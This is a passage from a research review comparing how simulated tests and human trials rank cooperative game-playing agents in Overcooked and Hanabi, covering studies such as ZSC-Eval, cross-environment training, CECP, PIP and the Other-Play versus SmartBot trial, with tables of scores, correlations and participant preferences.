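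| Layout | Simulated partner | Correlation, five agents | Correlation, four agents | Pairs in the human order, of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | ZSC-Eval partners | 0.90 | 0.80 | 5 |
| | Human proxy | 0.90 | 0.80 | 5 |
| | Self-play agents | 0.70 | 0.40 | 4 |
| Counter Circuit | ZSC-Eval partners | 1.00 | 1.00 | 6 |
| | Human proxy | 0.60 | 0.20 | 3 |
| | Self-play agents | 0.10 | −0.80 | 1 |

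In Coordination Ring, the figure for the ZSC-Eval partners falls from 0.90 to 0.80, and a random order of four agents would score at least 0.80 one time in six. In Counter Circuit, the human proxy orders half the pairs of agents correctly, which is what random guessing would average. The self-play partners almost reverse the human order.

The case for ZSC-Eval is stronger when the two layouts are combined. Across both, its partners put only one pair of the four agents in the wrong order. If the order in each layout were random, the squared rank differences would total this little or less in 7 of 576 cases, or about 1%. For the human proxy, the figure is 85 of 576, or about 15%. These figures treat the layouts as independent, but the same training methods produced the agents in both, so they probably overstate the evidence somewhat.

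The human proxy's result in Counter Circuit looks less poor given how much the human rankings differ between the two layouts. People scored highest with MEP in Coordination Ring and with HSP in Counter Circuit, and each of these agents came third in the other layout. The correlation between the two human rankings is 0.60, or 0.20 without the self-play agent. The proxy's ranking in Counter Circuit is identical to the human ranking in Coordination Ring, so both predict the human ranking in Counter Circuit equally well.

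Ranks also don't show how far apart the agents' scores are. A swap between two agents with nearly equal scores counts as much as a swap between two with very different scores, even though the first may be due to noise and would make little difference to a developer.

### Which agent a developer would have chosen

In Coordination Ring, MEP ranked first in all three simulated tests, and people also scored highest with it, so a developer could have used any of the tests to pick that agent.

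In Counter Circuit, the choice of test mattered:

- With the ZSC-Eval partners, a developer would have chosen HSP, which came first with people.
- With the human proxy, the choice would have been MEP, which came third.
- With the self-play agents, it would have been COLE, which came fourth and beat only the self-play agent.

The self-play partners also put HSP fourth, so even testing their top three agents with people would have missed the best one.

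The ZSC-Eval partners may give HSP an advantage, because HSP trains with partners of much the same kind. Both methods create partners by rewarding particular game events. The advantage would be similar to that of a clone-trained agent tested with another clone. The results from the two layouts do not show a clear bias. In Coordination Ring, HSP ranked one place higher with the ZSC-Eval partners than with people, but it ranked one place higher with the human proxy too, which has no connection to HSP's training method. In Counter Circuit, HSP ranked the same with the ZSC-Eval partners as with people.

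A bias would matter more where no human results could reveal it. Wang and colleagues tested the agents in nine Overcooked layouts but ran human trials in only two. They tested most methods at three population sizes, and HSP came first in 48% of the resulting rankings, followed by MEP with 30%. They also ran the benchmark in Google Research Football, a simulated football game, without human players.

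### When people adapt to a predictable partner

In an earlier study, people also adapted to a rigid agent when programs did not. In *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) developed COLE and compared it with MEP, Fictitious Co-Play, a population-trained agent and a self-play agent. They recruited 148 people at a university and kept 130 valid entries. Each participant played two games in each of the five original layouts, one with COLE and one with another of these agents, assigned at random.

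When paired with the human proxy from the 2019 study, COLE scored highest in every layout. With people, it scored highest in Forced Coordination, Counter Circuit and Asymmetric Advantages. In Cramped Room, it scored about the same with people as every other agent except the self-play agent, and in Coordination Ring, MEP scored slightly higher than COLE.

The recorded games suggested why. MEP always moved counterclockwise around the ring, so people could easily predict its moves and choose their own direction to suit. COLE changed its route depending on the situation, so it was harder to predict and conflicted more often with its human partners.

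Programs that did not adapt in this way did worse with MEP. Li and colleagues also paired each of the five agents with the other four, a test called inter-algorithm cross-play. In Coordination Ring, MEP had the lowest average score, 124.67, below even the self-play agent's 133.33. COLE had the highest, 166.32. Ranking the agents by this test would put MEP last in the one layout where people scored highest with it.

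Li and colleagues think people rated MEP favourably because its fixed route made it seem to understand and contribute more than it did. But teams with MEP also scored slightly higher. Being easy to predict is a real advantage for an agent meant to work with people, though that advantage may disappear with a beginner who does not notice the pattern.

The same mechanism may partly explain the self-play partners' errors in ZSC-Eval. COLE ranked second in Coordination Ring and first in Counter Circuit with self-play partners, but people ranked it fourth in both. A self-play partner keeps to its own convention, so an agent that changes its route to accommodate its partner has an advantage. With a person, both players may try to get out of each other's way at the same time. Neither study tested this explanation directly.

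The two human trials also gave opposite results for COLE in Counter Circuit. Li and colleagues found that people scored higher with COLE than with MEP or Fictitious Co-Play, while Wang and colleagues found that they scored lower. The teams may have tested substantially different agents, because Wang's team rebuilt COLE without the Shapley value, a calculation that the original uses to decide which earlier versions are hard to work with. In Li and colleagues' tests with the human proxy in Counter Circuit, COLE scored 82.0 with the Shapley value and 57.6 without it.

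### Later tests of the same kind

Researchers still select test partners from a larger pool. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026), for example, tests on a version of Overcooked where players see only part of the kitchen, and chooses 12 partners from 60 candidates for each layout. Two other recent studies include human trials and give very different impressions of how well simulated tests work.

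*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared seven training methods. In the paper's own method, the agent practises with partners that lose points for entering or approaching certain situations and therefore learn to complete the task in another way. This agent scored highest in all five layouts, both with human proxies and with 40 people. The proxies therefore identified the right winner each time, but even a rough test can usually identify an agent with such a large lead. In intra-algorithm cross-play, the new method scored 316 in Coordination Ring, where the next best scored 175, and 168 in Counter Circuit, where the next best scored 107.

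The contest was much closer in *CooT* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2025), a study by a different team that used ZSC-Eval's method of selecting partners and its BR-Prox score. The team's agent, also called CooT, adjusts its play using a record of recent games with its partner. They compared it with HSP, MEP and a clone. The clone imitated recorded best responses to simulated partners, so it was not a human proxy. They then tested all four agents with 36 people in Coordination Ring.

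| Agent | BR-Prox with simulated partners | Team score with people |
|---|---|---|
| HSP | 0.49 | 40.5 |
| MEP | 0.47 | 53.0 |
| CooT | 0.47 | 63.5 |
| Clone of best responses | 0.31 | 51.0 |

HSP had the highest BR-Prox but the lowest score with people. A developer who chose it would have had a selection regret of 23 points. The differences among the top three were well within the margin of error, so a careful developer would have treated them as tied and ruled out only the clone. That would hardly have helped, because the three remaining agents averaged 52.3 points with people, compared with 52.0 for all four.

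The result adds to the suspicion that this kind of test favours HSP but does not prove it. CooT and the clone learned from games with partners from the HSP training population, and neither did better than HSP in the simulated test. CooT may also have gained more from playing with people because each participant played eight rounds in a row with the same agent, which gave CooT time to adjust. But it also had time to adjust to the simulated partners, since it played 50 games in a row with each.

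### Opinions and scores

Participants in the ZSC-Eval trial also ranked the agents. After each game, they placed the latest agent in a list, and at the end of each layout they confirmed the full order. Wang and colleagues compared these rankings with the rankings by score for all seven agents and report that the two were generally consistent.

The design of the trial probably contributed to this agreement. Participants could see the current score during the game, earned a bonus if they reached 160 points with any agent, and were instructed to rank the agents by performance. The question on the ranking page was about each agent's ability to cooperate. Someone could rank an agent first because it delivered the most soups and still dislike playing with it, so these rankings may not show which partner people would rather have.

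At the end of the session, Li and colleagues asked people which agent they preferred. They converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 1, where values above 0.5 favour COLE. COLE averaged 0.88 against the self-play agent, 0.85 against Fictitious Co-Play, 0.70 against the population-trained agent and 0.68 against MEP. People preferred COLE to MEP overall, even though they had scored slightly higher with MEP in Coordination Ring. The question covered all five layouts, so the answers don't show whether people would have preferred MEP in that layout alone.

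In the CooT study, CooT scored highest and was also the most popular agent, chosen as the best by half of the 36 participants. Lower down the list, people rated HSP above the clone for collaboration (2.7 against 2.0) and adaptivity (2.2 against 1.8), even though they scored about ten points more with the clone.

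## Cross-environment training in Overcooked: the higher-scoring partner was not the preferred one

In most of the trials described so far, the agent that people scored highest with was also the one they liked best. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, found an exception. Their participants scored highest with an agent called E3T but gave better ratings to agents trained with a new method, cross-environment cooperation (CEC). The CEC agents had also come first in simulated tests, so those tests identified the partner people liked best but not the one they scored highest with.

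### One agent, many kitchens

Fictitious Co-Play trains an agent in one kitchen to raise its average team score across many partners. CEC instead pairs the agent with a copy of itself and trains it to raise their average score across many kitchens.

Self-play usually produces private conventions, which are of little use with strangers. Jha and colleagues reasoned that if the kitchen changed every game, a habit such as "always circle clockwise" would rarely help. An agent would have to learn what the task requires, such as bringing onions to whichever pot needs them, and this knowledge would also help with an unfamiliar partner.

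The first test was a small game in which two players start on opposite sides of an open grid and earn points only while they stand on different green squares. Self-play agents learn a fixed rule for who goes to which square, so agents from separate training runs often fail when paired. Fictitious Co-Play agents did better, but failed when the squares moved. The CEC agents trained with the players and squares in random positions and never saw the arrangement used in the test. With new partners, they scored 0.931, while a player that always responded perfectly would score 0.955.

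For Overcooked, the researchers wrote a program that can generate about 10^17 different kitchens. It takes the walls of one of the five original layouts and places at least one onion pile, plate pile, pot and serving counter where the players can reach them. It then adds more of these at random and sometimes rotates the kitchen. The program rejects any kitchen whose objects are in the same places as in an original layout, so those five layouts were new to the CEC agents.

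The researchers also made a separate version of CEC for each original layout by fine-tuning a trained agent there for 100 million more steps of self-play, a small addition to the 3 billion steps of the main training.

### The simulated order

The strongest rival was E3T (Efficient End-to-End Training), which Jha and colleagues describe as the best existing method for playing with new partners in a known kitchen. An E3T agent trains in a single kitchen with a partner that mixes the agent's own behaviour with random moves, while a second network learns to predict the partner's next move. The researchers compared E3T with CEC, Fictitious Co-Play and plain self-play, training six agents with each method. The E3T, Fictitious Co-Play and self-play agents trained in the same kitchens where the researchers later tested them.

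In intra-algorithm cross-play, fine-tuned CEC had the highest average score over the five original layouts. Ordinary CEC came second with 130.5 points, ahead of all three rivals, even though it had never trained on those layouts. Fine-tuned CEC's lead over Fictitious Co-Play and self-play was statistically significant, but the researchers report no such result for its lead over E3T.

Agents can also score highly in cross-play because every run learned the same convention. To check for this, the researchers paired agents from different methods. CEC agents did about as well in these games as agents trained with populations of partners. The researchers then used the scores to model a population of agents in which successful methods become more common. The population moved towards CEC or its fine-tuned version.

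In 100 newly generated kitchens, fine-tuned CEC averaged only 41.7 points, less than ordinary CEC, while Fictitious Co-Play and E3T scored zero. But for an agent that would work in one known kitchen, the simulated results favored fine-tuned CEC.

### What people scored and what they preferred

Jha and colleagues recruited 80 people through Prolific, 40 for Counter Circuit and 40 for Coordination Ring, which they considered the two hardest layouts. Each person played 200-timestep games with the different types of agent in random order. Each game used an agent from a different training run, so one unusually good or bad run could not determine a method's result. After every game, participants used seven scales to rate how well the agent adapted and coordinated, how consistent and human-like it was, whether it got in the way, how frustrating it was and how much they enjoyed the game.

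| Test | First | Next | Behind them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-play, five layouts | Fine-tuned CEC | CEC | E3T, Fictitious Co-Play, self-play |
| Team score with people, two layouts | E3T | Both versions of CEC | Fictitious Co-Play, self-play |
| Ratings by people, two layouts | Both versions of CEC | | E3T, Fictitious Co-Play, self-play |

Cross-play and human team scores agree on four of the six comparisons between the two versions of CEC and the three rivals. They agree when the rival is Fictitious Co-Play or self-play and disagree when it is E3T. This disagreement affects which agent comes first.

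The rating difference is better supported than the score difference. Participants rated fine-tuned CEC significantly above E3T (t = 3.12, p < 0.01). For team score, Jha and colleagues report that CEC significantly beat Fictitious Co-Play (p < 0.001), but they report no test of E3T's lead over CEC and describe CEC as approaching E3T's performance. People may therefore have scored about equally well with the two agents, but even then the scores would not explain why people clearly preferred CEC in their ratings.

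Participants who rated an agent highly on one scale tended to do so on the others. Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of this consistency, was about 0.87 out of a maximum of 1. This supports combining the seven ratings into one average. It does not show that the average predicts which agent people would rather play with again, because the researchers did not ask them.

### The cost of getting out of the way

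The most likely reason for the split between score and preference is that CEC agents gave way to people. Jha and colleagues noticed that these agents were much better at avoiding collisions and leaving room for the person, even when this lowered the score. They then counted collisions in the recorded games and found that CEC averaged the fewest of any agent. Participants also rated CEC the most adaptive and the least frustrating.

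Adapting to a person can lower the score when the person has a poor plan. Suppose one pot needs one more onion and the other is empty, but the person starts filling the empty one. The agent would deliver the first soup sooner by finishing the nearly full pot than by following the person's lead, but the person may feel ignored. People rated E3T as less adaptive than CEC, and Jha and colleagues suggest that E3T may have focused too much on the score.

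This explanation fits the results, but the study did not test it directly. The agents differed in many ways besides how readily they moved aside. To test it directly, researchers could change only how readily one agent moves aside and see whether its scores and ratings shift in opposite directions.

It is also unclear why cross-play favoured the agents that people liked. Two CEC agents can both give way, which prevents the jams that occur when two agents keep to different routes. A person can walk around a partner that doesn't give way, so in games with people, giving way may add fewer points but still make the game more pleasant. If so, cross-play scores reflected a quality that affected people's ratings more than the human team score. One study with five types of agent cannot establish that cross-play generally predicts preference better than performance.

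### CECP: the same winner in all three tests

CEC agents still form some conventions. Zhang and colleagues showed this in a simple foraging game, where two agents earn a reward only if both go to the same one of two goals. CEC agents handled new goal positions well, but their scores fell when they played with partners from other training runs. When both the partners and the goal positions were new, they earned about half as much as Zhang and colleagues' agent, CECP.

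CECP trains an agent with many partners in many kitchens. To create the partners, the researchers first train several self-play agents across generated kitchens and save early, middle and late snapshots of each. The CECP agent also learns to predict the next state of the game, which requires it to anticipate its partner's move. Jha and colleagues had tried a simpler combination, training an agent with E3T's partly random partner in many kitchens. That agent averaged only 28.2 points in cross-play on the original layouts, compared with 130.5 for ordinary CEC.

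CECP scored highest in cross-play, with the human proxy, and with people. If the winners of the two simulated tests were drawn at random from the six agents in the human trial, there would be a 1 in 36 chance that both matched the agent that scored highest with people. But the tests are not independent, since a much better agent is likely to win all of them. Researchers are also more likely to publish a new method when it wins.

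The agreement is harder to assess below first place. Zhang and colleagues compare CECP with its rivals but do not measure how well the three tests agree on the order of the other five agents (CEC, Fictitious Co-Play, MEP, CoMeDi and PACE, which is rewarded for working out what kind of partner it has). Cross-play in 100 generated kitchens clearly put CEC second, because the agents trained in a single kitchen failed there, but people did not play in those kitchens. The order of the single-kitchen agents can also change from one kitchen to another, and people played in only two of the five layouts over which Zhang and colleagues averaged the cross-play and proxy scores. A test that finds the best of six agents may therefore not put the rest in the right order.

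Score and preference agreed in this trial. Participants also rated CECP as getting in their way less than its rivals did, on much the same questionnaire as Jha and colleagues used. But the trial did not include E3T, the agent that had outscored CEC with people in 2025, so it cannot show whether CECP would both outscore E3T and be the more popular partner.

CECP may have earned good ratings without losing points because the way it adapts to its partner also helps the team score. In one situation in Coordination Ring, the agent holds an onion, the top pot needs one more and the right pot needs two. With a well-trained partner, CECP tends to put its onion in the right pot, leaving the partner to add another. With a less skilled partner, it more often finishes the top pot, so that at least one soup starts cooking.

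### When one agent is far ahead

A third trial, from October 2026, had a large gap in team scores, and most participants preferred the top-scoring agent. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* introduces PIP, an agent for kitchens where each player sees only the area nearby. PIP estimates where its unseen partner is and what the partner will do next. The human trial used a burrito-making game related to Overcooked, in which each player saw a seven-by-seven square of cells.

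The 66 participants played a two-minute game with each of three agents, PIP, GAMMA and GOAT, in random order and without knowing which was which. (GAMMA and GOAT are the two earlier methods that practise with generated partners.) They rated the agent after each game and ranked all three at the end. For the simulated tests, the researchers built and selected partners as in ZSC-Eval.

| Measure | PIP | GOAT | GAMMA |
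|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated partners, Open layout | 249.0 | 165.5 | 163.3 |
| Simulated partners, Hallway | 78.1 | 61.5 | 57.7 |
| Simulated partners, Forced Coordination | 25.4 | 19.0 | 19.8 |
| Simulated partners, Ring | 125.8 | 77.3 | 48.5 |
| Team score with people | 476.0 | 370.4 | 355.7 |
| People who ranked it first | 48 | 8 | 10 |
| Overall rating, from 1 to 7 | 5.27 | 3.18 | 3.45 |

People scored 28.5% more with PIP than with GOAT, and 48 of the 66 participants ranked PIP first. PIP's leads over both other agents, in score and in preference, were statistically significant. PIP also ranked first with the simulated partners in every layout, so a developer could have chosen it using any of these results.

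GOAT and GAMMA were much closer. GOAT had the higher team score with people and in three of the four simulated layouts, but people rated GAMMA higher in all six questionnaire categories. The team scores with people differed by 15 points, which is less than the standard error of either average, and the researchers did not test the difference in ratings. This pattern may be a smaller version of the split between E3T and CEC, or it may be noise.

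Together, the three trials suggest that team score predicts people's preferences well only when one agent is far ahead. An agent that delivers many more soups is probably easier to work with in several ways. When two agents deliver similar numbers, habits such as blocking the way can determine which one people prefer. A 2021 Hanabi trial fits this pattern, since people scored equally well with two agents but clearly preferred one.

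Although PIP had a large lead, 18 of the 66 participants ranked another agent above it. If people want different things from a partner, a single ranking cannot identify the best agent for each of them.

### Measuring whether an agent uses its partner's help

Team scores and ratings don't directly show whether two players worked together. In Counter Circuit, one player can make soup alone while the other stands still, so a capable person's work can hide an agent's failure to cooperate. *Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2026) measures cooperation from the players' actions.

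They describe each moment of the game as a list of facts, such as "there is an onion on the counter". Every action has preconditions, which must be true before a player can take it, and effects, which it makes true. Two actions by different players are interdependent if the effects of the earlier one supply a precondition of the later one:

add(a_j at time t) ⊆ pre(a_i at time t + k)

Here add lists the facts that player j's action makes true, and pre lists the facts that must be true before player i can take the later action. If j puts an onion on the counter and i picks it up, the two actions are interdependent.

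An interdependence counts as constructive only if the object passed between players contributes to the goal, for example by ending up in a soup. The object also must not move in a loop, meaning that the giver never gets it back in the same state and the receiver has not had it in that state before. These conditions rule out cases where players pass the same onion back and forth without achieving anything.

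Biswas and colleagues tested COLE, MEP, HSP and Fictitious Co-Play with 36 university students, including five in a pilot. They used two layouts: Forced Coordination, where the players must cooperate, and Counter Circuit, where cooperation is optional. The correlation between team score and the number of constructive interdependencies was 0.81 in Forced Coordination but only 0.19 in Counter Circuit, so a good score in Counter Circuit was weak evidence that the players had helped each other.

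The researchers also tested the agents with a human proxy and, in Counter Circuit, with a scripted partner that kept passing onions across the counter. The table gives the Counter Circuit results.

| Agent | Score, scripted partner | Score, proxy | Score, people | Constructive interdependencies, proxy | Constructive interdependencies, people | Share of people's attempts the agent ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
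| COLE | 36.0 | 100 | 76.2 | 7.52 | 1.89 | 70% |
| MEP | 43.3 | 140 | 50.0 | 1.05 | 0.92 | 82% |
| HSP | 0 | 160 | 41.1 | 4.50 | 1.38 | 81% |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 0 | 100 | 22.6 | 6.02 | 0.97 | 98% |

The proxy's scores predicted the human scores poorly, with a Spearman correlation of −0.11 between the two rankings. A developer who chose HSP, the proxy's winner, would have had a selection regret of 35 points, compared with an average of 29 for choosing at random. The scripted partner's ranking was closer to the human one, with a correlation of 0.74, but choosing its winner, MEP, would still have led to a regret of 26 points. HSP scored 160 with the proxy but 0 with the scripted partner, because it never picked up the onions left for it.

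The proxy was more useful when agents were ranked by constructive interdependencies. This ranking was nearly the same with the proxy as with people, with a correlation of 0.8, and COLE came first in both. COLE also had the highest team score with people. In Forced Coordination, the correlation is again 0.8 for constructive interdependencies, compared with 0.63 for team scores. A proxy may show which agents use a partner's work even when it poorly predicts how many soups the team will deliver.

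This is only a lead, because with four agents a correlation of 0.8 can easily arise by chance. The proxy scores are also questionable. They are all multiples of 20, the value of one soup, so they may come from single games instead of averages over many. The paper's text also calls MEP's 140 the highest proxy score in Counter Circuit, but its table lists 160 for HSP.

The human order is uncertain too. In the larger ZSC-Eval trial, the same four methods came out in nearly the reverse order in Counter Circuit (the correlation between the two human orders is −0.8). The research teams may have trained their agents differently, but a simulator's ranking cannot match both results.

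The measure helps explain what went wrong when a person gives an agent a low rating. For example, the action record can show that the agent left most of the person's onions on the counter. Researchers can also compute the measure in games between two programs, where nobody can fill in a questionnaire.

The measure cannot replace ratings, because people care about more than whether a partner uses their help. It does not count moving out of someone's way, which seems to have been one of the main reasons people liked CEC. It may also count an onion put down for convenience as an attempt to cooperate. Biswas and colleagues compare the measure with team scores but do not show that it predicts which partner people prefer.

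A further experiment added a reward for constructive interdependencies to the training of Fictitious Co-Play, MEP and HSP. All three types of agent learned to cooperate more in this sense, with little change in their task scores. People did not play with the retrained agents, so it is unknown whether people would like them better than the original ones.

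## Hanabi, 2021: equal scores and a clear preference for the rule-based partner

A 2021 Hanabi study had already found a split between score and preference like the one in the cross-environment study. Siu and colleagues had people play with two agents, one trained by reinforcement learning and one that followed hand-written rules. The learned agent did better in simulated tests. With people, the team scores did not differ detectably, but participants clearly preferred the rule-based agent.

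### What simulated tests predicted

The learned agent came from Other-Play, the training method that chose the 0.9 lever in the lever game. In the notation from the first section, ordinary self-play training looks for an agent i that maximises V(i, i), its average score with an exact copy. Other-Play maximises

the average over φ of V(i, φ(i)),

where φ is a random relabelling of Hanabi's five colours and φ(i) is a copy of the agent that sees the colours under the new labels. There are 120 possible relabellings, and each player gets a new one in every training game.

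Suppose an agent starts using a red hint to mean "play your first card". Its partner may see the hint as blue or green and misunderstand it, so the team loses points. Over many games, the agent learns to give hints whose meaning does not depend on a particular colour.

Shuffling the colours does not remove every private convention. Hu and colleagues found an Other-Play agent that used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", a convention that still works when the colours are shuffled. The agent in the 2021 trial was also trained to predict whether each card was playable, safe to discard or unknown, which encouraged it to rely on what the hints literally established.

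Arthur O'Dwyer wrote SmartBot, the rule-based agent. It hints at playable cards, warns its partner about valuable ones and draws inferences about its own hand. If several of its cards are playable, it prefers to play one that its partner does not know it has identified, so the partner does not need to use a hint on that card.

Other-Play had a published self-play score of 24.1, and SmartBot had 23.0, which was the highest for any rule-based agent at the time. Other-Play also had the highest published cross-play score of any Hanabi agent, 22.5. Siu and colleagues found no published cross-play or human results for SmartBot, so they based their forecast mainly on Other-Play's results.

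That record covered only partners trained by the same method. SmartBot would have looked just as good by this standard, because every copy follows the same rules, so its score with another copy is its self-play score.

The researchers expected people to score higher with Other-Play and to prefer it. Ross Allen, one of the researchers, explained why in an MIT Lincoln Laboratory article. If agents could play well together the first time they were paired, people who knew the game should be able to play well with them too. People would then prefer Other-Play, because they generally like things they do well with.

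### The trial

In the trial, 29 adults played online during a video call. After a practice game, each person played three games with one agent and three with the other. The researchers counterbalanced the order and did not tell participants which agent they were playing with. Each session took 1.5 to 2.5 hours.

After each game, participants rated 12 statements, such as "I do not trust the agent", on a seven-point scale. At the end, they answered eight questions comparing the two agents.

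Siu and colleagues analysed the team scores with a regression that included the agent, the participant's experience, the block (the first or second set of three games) and the game's position in the block. Neither the agent (t(158) = 0.374, p = 0.709) nor the participant's experience (p = 0.221) had a detectable effect on the score.

The only clear effect was a rise in scores from the first block to the second (p = 0.009). Scores may also have risen within each block, but this trend fell just short of significance (p = 0.061). The researchers attribute both patterns to people learning and adapting as they played. Without counterbalancing, this improvement would have favoured whichever agent came second. Fixed simulated partners, like the clone in the 2019 Overcooked study, do not improve with practice.

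### Why the scores may not have been equal

A p-value of 0.709 means that a difference at least as large as the one observed would be common if the two agents had the same true average, but it does not show that the averages are the same. A small or noisy trial can easily miss a real difference. Hanabi scores are noisy because some decks are much harder than others, and the researchers did not control which decks people got.

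The published block effect (a coefficient of 5.282 points with t = 2.636) has a standard error of about 2.0 points. If the trial measured the agent effect about as precisely, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 3.2 points in favour of one agent to 4.7 points in favour of the other. The trial therefore does not rule out that either agent is somewhat better, and a four-point difference would matter in a game with a maximum score of 25.

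Individual results varied widely. Among the five people whose totals differed most between the agents, four scored at least 28 points more over three games with Other-Play, and the fifth scored 57 points more with SmartBot. With only 29 participants, one such person can noticeably shift the average.

Simulated tests had predicted an advantage for Other-Play, but the 2021 trial, in which 29 people played six games each, did not find one. This is a weaker conclusion than that the two agents are equally good for practical purposes. Showing that would require an equivalence test, which checks whether the difference is smaller than a margin chosen in advance.

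### What people preferred

The direct comparison at the end of the session was much clearer. On average, people preferred playing with SmartBot, trusted it more and found it more reliable. They felt that they understood it better and that it better understood both them and the game. They also judged it the better Hanabi player, even though the team scores did not reflect this. All seven differences remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

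MIT Lincoln Laboratory reported that all 29 participants clearly preferred the rule-based agent, but the paper reports only a significant preference across the group.

The eighth question asked which agent caused more mental workload, and participants were split. A low workload can mean either that a partner is easy to play with or that the person has stopped trying, so the answers are hard to interpret. Participants' comments suggest that people often stopped trying with Other-Play. After it had failed to act on several hints, one person complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away". Another described SmartBot as dumb but workable, and thought that Other-Play seemed to know the rules but that its moves did not fit together as a teammate's should.

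Scoring well with Other-Play did not necessarily lead people to prefer it. Three people reached 24 points in a game with Other-Play, one of them twice, yet all three gave the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. The table shows their totals over three games with each agent, and those of the person with the highest total overall.

| Participant | Total with Other-Play | Total with SmartBot | Preference for SmartBot (7 is strongest) |
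|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 57 | 28 | 7 |
| 19 | 68 | 48 | 7 |
| 20 | 70 | 35 | 7 |
| 2 | 68 | 54 | 6 |

None of these four people preferred the partner they scored more points with. The researchers singled them out for their high scores, so they are not a representative sample, but they show that a large advantage in points was not always enough to make someone prefer Other-Play.

Across all the games, people's ratings of the team correlated modestly with the score, at about 0.28 for both "The team is playing well" and "This game went well". Their ratings of how well the agent was playing had no significant correlation with the score. People may have credited themselves for good results, or judged the agent by particular moves.

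### Experienced players disliked Other-Play most

Siu and colleagues divided the participants by self-reported experience into 19 experts and 10 novices. The two groups did not differ significantly in their ratings of SmartBot. Experts rated Other-Play lower than novices did on five statements, which covered team performance, teamwork, comfort, and how well the person and the agent understood each other. Most of these differences were larger than one standard deviation.

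Novices rated the two agents similarly on these statements. Because about two thirds of the participants were experts, the overall preference for SmartBot may largely reflect what experienced players want. A trial with beginners might have found a weaker preference or none.

Conventions are a likely explanation. Other-Play training prepares an agent for partners that have also trained to play with strangers. But people learning Hanabi often agree on conventions before a game and discuss what went wrong afterwards. An experienced player therefore expects certain hints to have certain meanings, while a novice has fewer expectations for an agent to violate. Hu and colleagues noticed that one of their Other-Play agents tended to use colour hints to tell its partner to save a card, which they considered easy to understand but not typical of seasoned players.

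Siu and colleagues suggest that experts normally save effort by recognising familiar situations, which is difficult with an unpredictable partner. In support, they note that more experienced players scored significantly higher with SmartBot but not with Other-Play. This evidence is weak because the correlations between experience and score were similar, at 0.25 for SmartBot and 0.19 for Other-Play, and the fact that only the first was statistically significant does not show that they differ.

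The trial also cannot show that people prefer rule-based agents in general. It compared one agent of each kind, and the two differed in many ways besides being rule-based or learned. A learned agent that followed familiar conventions might have been more popular than SmartBot.

### Cross-play can misjudge the size of a gap

The 2021 paper includes a survey of published scores for 18 Hanabi agents in two-player games. Only four had been tested with people.

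| Agent | Type | Self-play | Cross-play | With people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional AI | Rule-based | 12.6 | 13.8 | 15.0 |
| Implicature AI | Rule-based | 18.9 | Not available | About 15 |
| SAD+AUX | Learned | 24.0 | 21.1 | 9.2 |
| Other-Play | Learned | 24.1 | 22.5 | 15.8 |

SAD+AUX is the self-play method SAD with the helper task added. It scored 1.4 points lower than Other-Play in cross-play but 6.6 points lower with people.

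Siu and colleagues warn against comparing the survey's scores too directly, because the original studies differed in test conditions such as the number of self-play games and the choice of cross-play partners.

The survey's cross-play scores for SAD+AUX and Other-Play are averages that Hu and colleagues calculated after removing the worst of the 12 agents trained with each method. With all 12 agents included, SAD+AUX averaged 17.65 and Other-Play 22.07, a gap of 4.4 points. The difference between these averages and the survey's implies that the worst SAD+AUX agent scored only about half a point with the other 11, while the worst Other-Play agent scored about 20. Removing the worst agents therefore hid most of Other-Play's advantage, which was that its agents rarely failed completely with a new partner.

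Such failures were common when playing with people. In Hu and colleagues' trial, three wrong plays ended 85% of games with the self-play agent early, compared with 45% of games with Other-Play. The self-play agent in that trial came from an earlier project and was not one of the 12 in the cross-play average. It scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed only in their random seed.

Results for the two rule-based agents suggest that cross-play can also rank agents in the wrong order. Intentional AI had a much lower cross-play score than SAD+AUX, 13.8 against 21.1, but people scored about six points higher with it. Like Implicature AI, it is based on principles from the philosophy of language about how people cooperate in conversation. This may have helped people understand its hints.

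The reversal is only suggestive, because the agents played with different people and different cross-play partners. In cross-play, the SAD+AUX agents played with other agents trained by the same method. Intentional AI must have played with other programs, since playing with a copy of itself would have produced its self-play score.

### Another rule-based agent and another learned one, 2026

A larger Hanabi study also found that people rated a rule-based agent more highly than a learned one. In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (April 2026) had 94 students each play two games with another person, two with Piers and two with Rainbow. Piers is a rule-based agent whose strategy comes from human play. Rainbow learned Hanabi by reinforcement learning with Piers as its partner.

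The main purpose of the study was to test two new questionnaires. Both use a scale from 1 to 6 and have matching versions for human and AI partners:

- The Perceived Cooperativity Scale asks about the partner's behaviour in a single task. People rate statements such as "I had the feeling that the agent made clear what it wanted to achieve". The statements cover eight qualities of a good partner, including reliability, openness to guidance and awareness of its own limits.
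- The Teaming Perception Scale asks whether the players felt like a team. Its nine statements cover the team as a whole, the partner's contribution and the person's own contribution.

Attig and colleagues dropped one of the 15 statements in the first questionnaire, about whether the partner realised that the two players had different approaches, because it fitted poorly with the others and people were unsure how to answer it. The remaining 14 gave very consistent results. The researchers also tested both questionnaires with 182 people who used chatbots to check facts, and the first with 133 drivers who used Tesla's trip planner.

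The table shows the average ratings in Hanabi.

| Rating | Another person | Piers | Rainbow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived cooperativity | 4.1 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| Teaming perception, overall | 4.5 | 4.3 | 3.3 |
| The team as a whole | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| The partner's contribution | 4.4 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| The person's own contribution | 4.5 | 4.7 | 4.6 |

Attig and colleagues had predicted this order, with the human partner first and Rainbow last. Piers scored significantly higher than Rainbow on both questionnaires, by more than one standard deviation. It scored slightly lower than the human partner on the first questionnaire (p = 0.021), and the difference on the second was not significant.

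Participants learned whether each partner was a person or a program after playing with it but before rating it. This knowledge could have affected the comparison between Piers and the human partner, but it is less likely to explain the gap between Piers and Rainbow, since both were programs.

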